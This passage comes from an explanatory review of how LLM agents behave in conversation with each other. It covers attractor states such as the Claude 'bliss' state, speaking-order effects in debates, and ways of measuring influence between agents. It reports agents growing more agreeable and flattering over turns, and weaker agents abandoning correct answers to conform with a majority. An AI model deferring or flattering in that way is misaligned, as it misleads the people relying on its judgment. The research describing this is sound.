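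The 13% figure is the most interesting because those conversations began with a variety of specific tasks, some of them harmful. One that began with plans for a hidden criminal network ended in fragments of Buddhist verse. The opening prompt does not easily explain such an ending. However, Anthropic did not report disturbing a blissful conversation to see whether it returned to that state, and the runs had a fixed length.

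The state also depended on whether the copies were allowed to end the conversation at any time. When they were, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silence.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how specific the state was to certain models. Anthropic had each of several models hold 200 conversations with itself, each 30 turns long, using variants of an instruction to act freely.

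| Model | Reported end state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Bliss: ecstatic affirmations, infinity symbols, celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

From the 4.5 generation onwards, bliss no longer appeared. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. In all these generations, conversations lose direction without an outside goal. Some copies invented a small project to work on together but dropped it within a few turns.

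### End states in other models

Models from other developers settle into different habits. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model, started from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and then keep refining them. When the opening message asked for a conversation about climbing, two copies drifted into comparing climbing gyms' grading systems and ended up repeating one line about them to each other.

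The post also describes an attempt to keep GPT-5.2 out of this state with a system prompt that asked for natural conversation and forbade frameworks, version numbers, code, decision trees and several related things. The copies began by chatting about why busy days feel alike. By turn 22, one was asking the other to choose from lists of words so that it could select a ten-minute exercise. The conversation seems to have returned to the attractor despite the prompt. But when the experimenter combined the prohibitions with a request to talk about climbing, all three runs stayed on climbing to the end, in very technical detail. The tendency towards designing systems is therefore strong, but it can be overcome. These conversations are illustrations rather than counted results, so they give little evidence of how often either outcome occurs.

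Clusters of similar outputs are weaker evidence of attractors. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 1,000 long conversations between people and chatbots and asked which part of each felt "most alive". Four clustering methods each found five groups of answers. A simple classifier could predict an answer's group from the conversation with a kappa of 0.505 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One group, with sensual language, reflected the roughly 20% of conversations that were close to pornographic. The answers thus reflected their starting points, and the experiment included no further turns in which they might have converged. Bricknell presents the clusters as only tentative attractors, and they could equally be five common kinds of reply to one unusual question.

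### Ko and Geiping's debates

Ko and Geiping made the most detailed measurements of attractors between different models, using the two-sided, 20-turn debates described earlier. The 20 topics ranged from school uniforms to the death penalty. Both agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed-play. The main comparison covered seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, in ten-turn conversations.

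The researchers converted every response into an embedding of 384 numbers. Responses on the same topic, such as zoos, resemble one another regardless of which agent wrote them, so the researchers subtracted the topic's average embedding from each response's embedding. The resulting topic-centred embedding mostly reflects how a response differs from others on the same topic. A conversation's endpoint is its last response.

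In self-play, the models' average paths began close together and separated over the turns. To measure how distinct the endpoints were, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score for each model A:

S(A) = min<sub>B≠A</sub> d²(A, B) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the mean squared distance of A's endpoints from their own average, and d²(A, B) is the mean squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 to mean that the nearest other model is further away than the model's own spread. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

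A score above 1 is guaranteed, however. Expanding the squares gives

d²(A, B) = W(A) + (mean squared distance of B's endpoints from A's average)

so S(A) is always 1 plus something that cannot be negative. Two models with exactly the same distribution of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models score lower than that: Nemotron, Grok, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus. Gemini Flash's endpoints lie closer to the average endpoint of each of these models than that model's own endpoints do.

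Other results provide some evidence for the basins. When Ko and Geiping projected the endpoints onto the two directions in which self-play varied most, the models separated much more clearly. Conversations in which neither agent had a side also ended in model-specific regions, as did repeated runs with different random seeds. The models seem to have recognisable ways of ending a debate, although individual endings vary a lot.

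A model can have a recognisable style without its conversations settling into an attractor. If self-play drew conversations on different topics together, their endpoints should lie closer together than their first turns. The spread across topics fell to between 60% and 87% of its initial value for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen. It grew for the other five models, and more than doubled for Claude Opus. Ko and Geiping fairly call the regions "attractor-like". They did not test whether conversations return to these regions after a disturbance.

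### How far partners pull each other

To see what a partner changes, Ko and Geiping compared each model's mixed-play endpoint with the two self-play endpoints on the same topic. Let s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> be the self-play endpoints, and m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub> the endpoints when A and B debate each other. The line from s<sub>A</sub> to s<sub>B</sub> is the self-play axis, v = s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>. The partnerward pull on A is the distance A moved along this line, as a fraction of its length:

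α<sub>A</sub> = (m<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>) · v / ‖v‖²

An α of 0 means that A did not move towards B's usual endpoint, and an α of 1 means that it moved the whole way along the axis. Three further measures complete the description:

- The dominance of A over B is α<sub>B</sub> − α<sub>A</sub>. It is positive when B moves further towards A than A moves towards B.
- Contraction is 1 − ‖m<sub>A</sub> − m<sub>B</sub>‖ / ‖s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>‖, the fraction by which the distance between the two models shrinks.
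- Off-axis drift is the distance a model moved at right angles to the axis, divided by the axis length.

An example with two dimensions instead of 384 shows how α, dominance and contraction are related. Suppose A ends self-play at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0). When they debate each other, A ends at (0.27, 0.7) and B at (0.4, 0.7). Along the axis between their self-play endpoints, which has length 1, A has moved 0.27 toward B, so its α is 0.27. B has moved from 1 to 0.4, so its α is 0.6, and A's dominance is 0.6 − 0.27 = 0.33. The models are now 0.13 apart instead of 1, which is a contraction of 0.87.

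Yet both models also moved 0.7 upwards, away from how either behaves in self-play. For A, this is more than twice the movement towards its partner. The pull does not determine whether two models end up alike. If B had drifted down to (0.4, −0.7) instead, both pulls and the dominance would be the same, but the models would be 1.41 apart and the contraction would be −0.41.

The real results show the same pattern. Nearly all endpoints had an α between 0 and 1, with model averages from 0.266 to 0.665, while off-axis drift averaged 0.817. Two models with typical pulls of about 0.45 each would together cover 90% of the axis between them, but the average contraction was only 23.6% because most of the remaining distance lies in other directions.

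| Pair | Dominance of the first model | Contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Nemotron | 0.538 | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini | 0.507 | 32.2% |
| Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash | 0.484 | 36.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash | 0.396 | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 0.364 | 68.0% |
| Claude Haiku and Qwen 3.5 | 0.042 | 26.9% |
| Gemini Flash and Grok 4.1 | 0.332 | −1.3% |

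Claude Haiku was the hardest model to move, with an average α of 0.266. It had positive dominance over all five of its partners, though its lead over Qwen was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1 nano was the easiest to move, with an α of 0.665, but the two figures are harder to compare because GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model. The 17 results include the pairing of Grok and Qwen in both orders. Qwen dominated in each, by 0.227 and 0.264, which suggests that the measure is reasonably repeatable.

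### Pull without influence

A weakness of the formula for α is that it uses A's self-play endpoint twice, as the start of both A's movement and the axis. Random error in that endpoint therefore affects both, and the two effects do not cancel.

Suppose A ignores B completely and ends every conversation, in self-play or mixed play, at either (0, 0.5) or (0, −0.5) at random. B always ends self-play at (1, 0). Half the time, A's self-play and mixed-play runs end at the same point, and α is 0. Otherwise, A appears to have moved one unit straight up or down. Because the axis slopes slightly in the same direction, α is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. The average α is therefore 0.2, although B had no influence.

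With many dimensions, the average α for a model that ignores its partner is roughly

σ<sub>A</sub>² / (D² + σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)

where D is the distance between the two models' average endpoints on a topic and σ² is the variance of each model's endpoint from run to run. If the two variances are equal and much larger than D², α approaches 0.5 and off-axis drift approaches 0.87. The reported values are uncomfortably close to these.

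The appendices address only part of this problem. To estimate how much off-axis drift to expect without interaction, Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed-play endpoint with one of the same model's self-play endpoints on a different topic. This gave a drift of 0.752, compared with 0.817 in real mixed-play, so almost all of the mixed-play drift reflects the ordinary variety of a model's endpoints. For GPT-4.1 nano, the real drift was even smaller than this baseline. There is no equivalent baseline for α, and the confidence intervals cannot replace one because they come from resampling the same endpoints, with the same errors. Replacing the mixed-play endpoint with one from a second self-play run on the same topic would show how much α to expect by chance.

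Noise probably does not explain Claude Haiku's dominance, though. A model with more variable endpoints should appear easier to move, and Haiku's endpoints varied more across topics (a spread of 0.300) than those of Gemini Flash (0.072) or GPT-4o mini (0.143). If variation between runs follows the same order, noise would make Haiku look like the more movable partner in both pairs, but Haiku appeared much less movable in both. GPT-4.1 nano's spread was 0.384, much larger than GPT-4o mini's, so noise may well have contributed to its high α.

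Contraction does not have this flaw because it uses each endpoint only once, but it has a simpler explanation than attraction between basins. The two mixed-play endpoints come from the same conversation, where both agents are probably discussing the same point, while the two self-play endpoints come from separate conversations that may have drifted to different points. That difference alone should produce some contraction.

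### Which habits and stances spread

The embeddings do not show what an agent picked up from its partner. Ko and Geiping therefore had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each message for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (comments on the conversation itself). They defined the transfer of a trait from A to B as B's average score in debates with A minus B's average score in self-play. This measure avoids the problem with α because an error in B's self-play score is as likely to lower the result as to raise it.

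Claude Haiku used far more meta-commentary in self-play than any other model, scoring 0.331 against 0.116 for Qwen, the next highest in the main analysis. Haiku also raised its partners' meta-commentary scores by 0.151 on average, while no other model raised them by more than 0.035. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two agents had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation as well. Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini.

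This is good evidence of a modest kind of influence. When one agent asks whether a discussion has become circular, a relevant reply has to be about the discussion. To show that Gemini had moved into Haiku's attractor, an experimenter would have to replace Haiku with another partner and see whether the habit lasted.

Much of the change over time did not depend on particular partners. Across the conversations, average agreement rose from 0.279 in the first turns to 0.688 in the last, and rebuttals became less than half as common. Vocabulary shrank, and consecutive messages shared more of their wording, particularly with GPT, Gemini and Nemotron agents. The messages did not become more similar in meaning in the same way, and the discussions kept moving away from their original topics.

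After every turn, the agents also rated six statements about the topic on a scale from 1 to 5. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level, with Grok more supportive of the positions under discussion and Claude Haiku slightly below the midpoint. With assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents moved towards neutral from both directions, and some GPT agents that began as opponents became more supportive. Grok agents kept their sides, but supporters and opponents ended up close together in the embedding space. Agents can therefore come to write alike while they still disagree, and embeddings alone would not reveal the disagreement.

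### Why conversations settle

One explanation is that small biases accumulate, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) illustrates with the repeated copying of AI images. A model that is slightly warm and slightly inclined to philosophy reads messages from a partner with the same inclinations and replies a little more strongly. If each message were 5% more effusive than the last, effusiveness would be 1.4 times its initial level after seven turns and 4.3 times after 30. This fits Claude Opus 4's gradual shift toward bliss and the absence of bliss in conversations that ended early. However, such growth leads to a stable end state only if something stops it. The account also does not predict which bias will dominate, so it needs to be combined with facts about how a model was trained.

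Ko and Geiping connect attractors with the idea that a model without a human partner falls back on the character its training reinforced most. The differences between models and between generations of Claude support a role for training. But this character cannot simply be the helpful assistant, because the bliss state grew out of philosophical conversations about AI, a type of conversation in which Lu and colleagues saw models move away from their assistant default.

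*models have some pretty funny attractor states* examines the effect of training directly by testing intermediate versions of OLMo, an open model. After 6,000 steps of fine-tuning on example replies, all five test conversations locked into word-for-word loops of offers to help. A later stage, which trained the model on preferences between replies, made the conversations more varied. Late in reinforcement learning, four of the five conversations turned into brief meditative lines. The finished models had no single typical ending. The post was testing the idea that unusual conversations return a model to its state before any of this training, when it merely continued text. The loops of polite offers fit that idea badly, since they look like products of the fine-tuning. Five conversations per version are too few to establish the order of these changes.

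The rule that nobody may leave is the best-supported cause of the final loops, because it is the only cause an experiment has removed. Claude Opus 4 stopped after about seven turns when it could, while Claude Mythos Preview spent many of its conversations talking about its failure to stop when it could not. The loops do not require both agents to speak as AIs. In another conversation from the same post, one Claude agent played a bored office worker, and the exchange still ended in a long series of goodbyes, during which the worker closed the laptop and then kept writing.

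An experimenter could help separate these causes by interrupting two agents that are exchanging emoji with an unrelated task, then letting them continue talking after they finish it. If the emoji resulted from small biases that built up step by step, the agents should need many turns to return to them. If the agents were copying the recent transcript, they should return to emoji almost immediately, and deleting the old exchange from their context should prevent this quick return.

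## How speaking order changes the outcome

An agent can respond only to messages sent before its turn, so the order of turns determines who can influence whom at each point in a discussion.

### Turn-taking protocols

Most debates between agents follow one of two protocols. In simultaneous rounds, all agents answer at once and read one another's answers before the next round. In a sequential debate, agents speak one at a time, and each reads everything that came before. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) classified 151 debate designs from 141 studies. Of these, 47.0% used simultaneous rounds, 42.4% sequential turns and 8.0% a mixture.

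A sequential debate doesn't need a fixed order. A moderator, which *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (2024) calls a turn manager, can choose each speaker, or the agents can decide among themselves. *Who Speaks Next?* (2024) applies rules from research on human conversation to agents that play murder mystery games. If the current speaker addresses an agent, that agent must speak next. Otherwise any agent may speak. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) reports that predicting the next speaker from the conversation works well when someone has been addressed but poorly when anyone may speak, because the same history can lead to different speakers.

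Suppose agents A, B and C have to say whether 221 is prime. The table shows which messages each has read when it answers. A1 is A's first answer, A2 its second, and so on. In the last row, a moderator calls on C, A, C, B and A, in that order.

| Protocol | Before A1 | Before B1 | Before C1 | Before A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous rounds | nothing | nothing | nothing | A1, B1, C1 |
| Fixed order A, B, C | nothing | A1 | A1, B1 | A1, B1, C1 |
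| Moderator's choice | C1 | C1, A1, C2 | nothing | C1, A1, C2, B1 |

Suppose agent A thinks 221 is prime, while agent B, working alone, would notice that it equals 13 × 17. If the agents answer simultaneously in each round, the others see B's factorisation before giving their second answers. If they answer in a fixed order, B reads A's answer first and may simply agree, in which case nobody sees the factorisation.

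When a moderator or the agents choose the order, it is hard to tell whether speaking early helps. A moderator might call first on the agent with the best argument, which would probably have prevailed anyway. Researchers studying order therefore need to assign the positions themselves.

### One strong agent and two weak ones

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested speaking order in groups of three agents, two running on the same weaker model and one on a stronger model. The strong agent spoke either first (S-W-W) or last (W-W-S). The order stayed fixed for four rounds, and the majority of the agents' final answers became the group's answer. The researchers paired each of five weak models (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and Ministral 14B) with each of two strong ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash). All ten combinations answered about 800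 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SuperGPQA and AQuA-RAT).

To measure influence, Xu and colleagues also had each model answer every question alone. Let a<sub>S</sub> be the strong model's answer alone, a<sub>W</sub> the weak model's answer alone and a<sub>F</sub> the group's final answer. The strong agent's influence is the share of questions with a<sub>F</sub> = a<sub>S</sub>, counting only those where

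a<sub>S</sub> ≠ a<sub>W</sub> and a<sub>F</sub> is either a<sub>S</sub> or a<sub>W</sub>

If, when answering alone, the strong model picks B and the weak model picks H, a final answer of B counts for the strong side and a final answer of H counts for the weak side. The measure excludes questions that end in an answer neither side started with, such as C, and questions on which the two models agreed from the start. About 45% of questions remain.

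| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's influence | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Group accuracy | 68.78% | 66.43% |

The strong agent had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 pairings of a model combination with a benchmark. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 of the 40 pairings, lower in eight and the same in two. Order mattered most on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the strong agent's average influence fell from 81% to 45% when it no longer spoke first. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the weak model and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the strong one, it fell from 80% to 22%.

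Speaking last reduced the strong agent's influence less when its performance advantage over the weak agent was larger. For each extra percentage point by which the strong agent outperformed the weak one when each worked alone, the effect of speaking order on influence shrank by about 0.39 points. The effect of speaking order on accuracy did not change detectably.

Accuracy rose less than the shift in influence would suggest. Alone, the strong models got 62.32% of questions right and the weak ones 41.29%, a gap of 21 points that comes entirely from questions on which they disagree. If speaking first had won the strong agent a random 21% of those disagreements, accuracy would have risen by about 21% of the gap, or 4.4 points. It rose by 2.34 points, so order probably matters most for questions on which the strong model's advantage is smaller than usual.

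### Agreeable and stubborn agents

Xu and colleagues then kept the strong agent last and tried to restore its influence with persona prompts. Each prompt set either agreeableness or extraversion to high or low, set four other personality traits to neutral, and included instructions on how to behave. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with agents that had no persona prompt.

| Persona prompt | Strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
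|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, low agreeableness | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent, high agreeableness | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents, low agreeableness | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weak agents, high agreeableness | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Strong agent low, weak agents high agreeableness | +12.60 | +0.80 |
| Strong agent, high extraversion | −3.04 | −2.21 |
| Strong agent, low extraversion | −4.14 | −2.53 |
| Weak agents, high extraversion | +3.92 | +0.09 |
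| Weak agents, low extraversion | +3.94 | +0.78 |

Influence shifted towards the less agreeable side. This partly tests whether agents follow instructions, since the low-agreeableness prompt told them to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". Xu and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that named the trait without describing any behaviour, using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Influence still shifted in the same direction, with the strong agent's influence at 82.71% with low agreeableness and 78.56% with high, compared with about 80% for the same models without a persona. The gain in accuracy did not recur for this pair, which scored 74.17% with low agreeableness and 74.4% without a persona.

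Extraversion mainly affected length, with agents told to be extraverted generally writing longer justifications than those told to be reserved. Influence did not follow the trait, since the side with the personality prompt lost three to four points whether its extraversion was high or low. The prompt itself may have caused that loss, because the comparison agents had no personality instructions. Testing a prompt that set all five traits to neutral would show whether it did.

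The table also shows that giving the strong agent more influence does not always make the group more accurate. The strong agent had the most influence when it was made stubborn and the weak agents were made agreeable, but the group was less accurate than when the only change was making the strong agent stubborn. In a hypothetical set of 20 disagreements, the strong agent is right 12 times, the weak agents 5 times and neither 3 times. A group that always follows the strong agent gets 12 right. If good arguments usually persuade the agents, the strong agent might instead prevail in 11 of the 12 cases where it is right, 1 of the 5 where the weak agents are right and 2 of the other 3. Its influence then drops from 100% to 70%, but the group gets 15 right.

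The real groups benefited from discussion. Even when the strong agent spoke last and the agents had no personas, the groups were right 66.43% of the time, about four points more often than the strong model alone. Weak agents that defer too easily probably give up some of the correct answers that produce this gain.

### First position or majority pressure

In the study by Xu and colleagues, a strong agent that speaks last faces two opponents that usually agree, because they run on the same model and one has read the other's answer. Xu and colleagues describe their result as a first-speaker bias, but the strong agent may give way either because its opponents spoke earlier or because they outnumber it.

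In one published debate, for example, agents had to say which measurement determines the dimensions of a machine key, a small part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft when it answered alone. When it answered after two Flash Lite agents that had chosen the thickness of the key, it gave their answer too, and no agent gave the correct one. With the low-agreeableness prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its correct answer, and both Flash Lite agents switched to that answer in the next round.

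The two speaking orders, S W W S W W… and W W S W W S…, are the same repeating cycle with different starting points. After the opening turns, the strong agent (S) always speaks after two weak ones (W). The weak agents, who hold two of the three votes, have read four messages from the strong agent before their final answers in the first order and three in the second. The extra message probably matters little, because agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by round four in a pilot test. Most of the 21-point difference must therefore come from the first few messages.

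Xu and colleagues did not test the cycle's remaining starting point, W-S-W, in which the strong agent reads one weak answer before giving its own, instead of none or two. If the advantage comes mainly from opening the debate, the strong agent's influence should be close to the 58.83% of W-W-S, since a weak agent opens in both orders. If the pressure comes mainly from facing two agents who agree, its influence should stay closer to the 79.84% of S-W-W.

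An intermediate result would be ambiguous, because moving the strong agent forward also lets it speak before one of the weak agents. Researchers could separate the two effects completely by keeping the strong agent third and replacing one of the two weak agents' messages with unrelated filler, as Lorè and colleagues did in their replays.

### Debates without a majority

In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) ran debates between two agents, so neither could be outnumbered. The agents argued opposite sides of a question, such as whether museums should be free, and each tried to convince the other. The agent that spoke first won more than half the time with every model.

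| Model | Starter argues for | Starter argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral 24B | 58% | 62% |

Speaking first can therefore help even without a majority. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the opening argument acts as an anchor or that agents tend to agree with what they read, but did not test either explanation.

Part of the advantage may come from the rules. If a debate ends as soon as one agent gives in, the second speaker has the first chance to lose. Suppose each agent gives in with probability c every time it reads an argument. The starter then wins with probability

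c + (1 − c)²c + (1 − c)⁴c + … = 1 / (2 − c)

The civil debates averaged about eight or nine arguments, which corresponds to a c of about 1/8 and a win rate of 53%. Under this simple model, the rules would explain only a few percentage points of the advantage, and less in longer debates.

### The cost of speaking first

The first speaker also has to act before learning anything from the others. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured a disadvantage of this in a scheduling task. Five agents, each with a private calendar, had to arrange five meetings one after another, with three participants in each. Agents incurred a penalty for moving an existing appointment. The study used seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and mixed different models in the same group.

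The researchers measured lost privacy by how much an agent's messages shifted the others' beliefs about its calendar. If an observer's belief that slot k is taken moves from 0.5 to b<sub>k</sub>, the loss is

Σ<sub>k</sub> |b<sub>k</sub> − 0.5|

Zou and colleagues asked the agents after each meeting how their beliefs had changed and counted only changes towards the truth. They scaled the results so that the largest possible change in belief about one slot counts as 1. After subtracting a baseline for necessary communication, first speakers lost 4.71 and later speakers 3.78. The difference was statistically significant for six of the seven models, but not for Llama 4 Maverick. They attribute it to first speakers proposing times or ruling them out before seeing how much the others will reveal.

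First speakers gained no detectable advantage. Their appointments cost 1.84 more than in the best possible schedule, compared with 1.86 for later speakers (p = 0.69). The agents were working towards a shared schedule, so a good first proposal might have saved everyone the same amount. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about who would win a disagreement.

### Speaking early and being read last

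*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) seems to find an advantage for the last speaker rather than the first, but "last" refers to position in a list of answers. The agents debated in simultaneous rounds. Each answered alone, then read a list of the others' answers and updated its own.

In one experiment, a Qwen2.5 7B agent read 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to a logic puzzle. The table shows how often its updated answer was correct on three puzzles.

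| Order of the list | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers first, incorrect last | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Incorrect answers first, correct last | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| Alternating | 56% | 44% | 14% |

When the two sides were equal in number, the order of the text almost completely determined the result. Even ten incorrect answers placed after 40 correct ones reduced accuracy to about half or lower.

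The effect was much weaker in more capable models. In ten-agent debates on logic problems, moving the correct answers to the end of the list raised accuracy by 22.8 points for Qwen2.5 3B, 11.4 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.2 for GPT-4o mini. It did not change the accuracy of qwen-plus, which was already at 94%. Outside an experiment, nobody knows which answers are correct, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the most common answer last. This raised accuracy by 8.8 points for Qwen2.5 3B and 2.0 for GPT-4o mini.

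These results are compatible with a first-speaker advantage. All the answers on Zhang and colleagues' lists existed before the models read them, so an answer at the top could not influence the later ones. Order could only affect how much weight the models gave to each part of the text, and these models gave more to the end.

In a sequential debate, the first message can also shape the later ones. If A says that 221 is prime and B and C agree, A's answer is also the last one everyone reads before the second round. If B had disagreed and persuaded C, the last answer would be B's instead. An early speaker therefore benefits most when the next speakers repeat its answer.

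When agents answer simultaneously, each forms its answer independently, which removes the first speaker's advantage in the opening round. The agents still read one another's answers in some order. Shuffling that order separately for each reader would stop the same agent from always appearing last.

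## Measuring one agent's influence on another

An agent can read a message and ignore it, so the speaking order shows only who had a chance to influence whom. Researchers use the word "influence" for three relations between agents A and B:

- Exposure: B received A's messages.
- Prediction: knowing A's messages helps an observer predict B's.
- Causation: B would have said something else if A's messages had been different or absent.

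Suppose agents A and B have the same instruction to recommend the cheapest supplier. A recommends it, and B reads A's message and does the same. A's message predicts B's reply, but B would have recommended the same supplier if A had said nothing.

### Exposure and attention

An exposure graph has an arrow from each agent to every agent that has received its messages. Liu and colleagues weight each arrow by the messages sent along it, counting older messages less, and scale the weights so that the arrows into each reader sum to one. They contrast this with a realised-influence graph, whose weights represent how much a reader's next answer draws on each source. The two graphs differ when attention is limited, because an agent with twenty messages in its prompt may base its answer on two of them.

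To derive the realised-influence graph, Liu and colleagues multiply each exposure weight by the source's social power, which is high if many agents read that source, especially agents that others read in turn. The product is a score s<sub>ij</sub> for reader i and source j, and the reader gives the source the weight

C<sub>ij</sub> = s<sub>ij</sub><sup>1/β</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> s<sub>ik</sub><sup>1/β</sup>

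where β is the attention width. If three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these are also their weights when β = 1. With β = 0.1 the top source gets 99% of the weight, and with β = 10 the three get 35%, 33% and 32%.

These weights come from a formula, not from observing the agents. In the simulations, β is a setting of the program that writes the prompts. The program adds messages from the sources in order of weight, heaviest first, until the included sources account for 90% of the total weight. The reader in the example therefore sees one message at β = 0.1 and all three at β = 10. In practice, the realised-influence graph is a narrower exposure graph.

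An agent's answer can depend on which messages the program leaves out of its prompt. In one problem, four agents running on Qwen2.5 7B had to choose a refuge after a chemical spill. The facts given to all four favoured Maple Lodge, but one agent was also told that the road there had washed out, and another that Cedar Station had a working radio. Agent 3, which had no private facts, wrongly chose Maple Lodge when its prompt contained only the central agent's message, but chose Cedar Station when the prompt contained everyone's messages. In groups of 24 agents working on similar problems, with a central agent that always gave a wrong answer, accuracy was 9% with narrow attention and 73% with wide attention.

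Liu and colleagues have some indirect evidence on the separate question of how much the messages agents do receive influence them. When agents estimated a number, the formula predicted the groups' final estimates fairly well (R² = 0.74). This supports the weights for a group as a whole more than for any particular pair of agents.

### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures how much one process helps to predict another. For agents A and B it is

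TE<sub>A→B</sub> = H(B<sub>t</sub> | B's past) − H(B<sub>t</sub> | B's past and A's past)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose A tosses a fair coin every round and B always shows A's previous result. B's own past says nothing about its next result, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding A's past leaves none, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit. In the other direction it is 0, because nothing helps to predict A's next toss. Mutual information has no direction, and between the two results of the same round it would be zero.

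A coin has two outcomes, but a message has far too many possible wordings for anyone to count how often each one follows a given history. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, therefore let a language model supply the probabilities. Their semantic transfer entropy from A to B is the average of

log₂ p(B's message | whole conversation) − log₂ p(B's message | conversation without A's part)

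If A's messages raise the probability of a word in B's reply from 0.125 to 0.25, that word contributes log₂ 0.25 − log₂ 0.125 = −2 − (−3) = 1 bit. If the probabilities of the reply's other three words stay the same, the average is 0.25 bits per word. A word that A's messages make less likely contributes a negative amount.

The scoring model receives the same transcript whether A is included or left out. To leave A out, the program blocks attention from B's new message to A's recent ones and changes nothing else. Deleting A's messages instead would shift the position of all the later text and change how the model represents the replies to A. However, blocking can let A's content through indirectly. If C has repeated A's argument, the model can still use it when scoring B's message, and B's own earlier replies contain traces of what A said. The score also measures the influence of only one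 agent at a time, so it misses information that is available only from several agents together.

Goodall and colleagues tested the measure on 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The persuader's messages contributed 1.70 bits per token to predicting the other person's, compared with 0.05 bits in reverse. The persuader's contribution was larger in 98% of the conversations, and the gap was similarly wide with two other scoring models.

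Part of this gap may reflect who asks the questions. The reply "Yes, two" is hard to predict without the question "Do you have children?", but a persuader with a list of questions would have asked that question regardless of what the other person had just said. The score also did not predict who donated (p = 0.84).

Among persuasive strategies, the largest reductions in score came with telling a personal story, citing credentials, and making a small request to prepare for a larger one. Goodall and colleagues suggest that such content is self-contained. A story about the persuader's childhood may move the listener, but it does little to narrow down the next reply, which might be "I see" with or without the story. A low score therefore doesn't imply weak persuasion. A high score isn't always a good sign either. In 133 counselling sessions, the therapist's words predicted the client's much better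 in the low-quality sessions (1.62 bits per token) than in the high-quality ones (0.76), probably because poor therapists steered the conversation more.

The other conversations in the tests were 3,000 dialogues between "rigid" and "flexible" characters, and GPT-5-nano wrote both sides of each in a single reply. Goodall and colleagues have not tried the measure on groups of working agents, where shared prompts would be a particular problem. If A and B are working through the same checklist and A is one item ahead, A's messages will predict B's very well. A scoring model that is not given the checklist would count all of this as transfer.

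Researchers could remove much of this error by scoring B's messages with B's own model and full prompt. The prediction without A would then account for most of what B was inclined to say, so the remaining difference would be close to a causal effect.

Blocking attention inside the agent itself has limits, though. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) blocked attention in agents that had read a message from a disagreeing peer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the block pushed agents further from the peer's answer than replacing the message with filler did. In Qwen3.5 9B, a fifth of the peer's effect remained. Most of this model's layers carry context in a running summary instead of using ordinary attention, so the block doesn't apply to them.

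### Rerunning a conversation without a message

The most direct test of causation is to rerun the conversation with one message removed or replaced. Researchers restore everything to its state just before that message, let the agents continue many times with the message and many times without it, and compare how often each outcome occurs.

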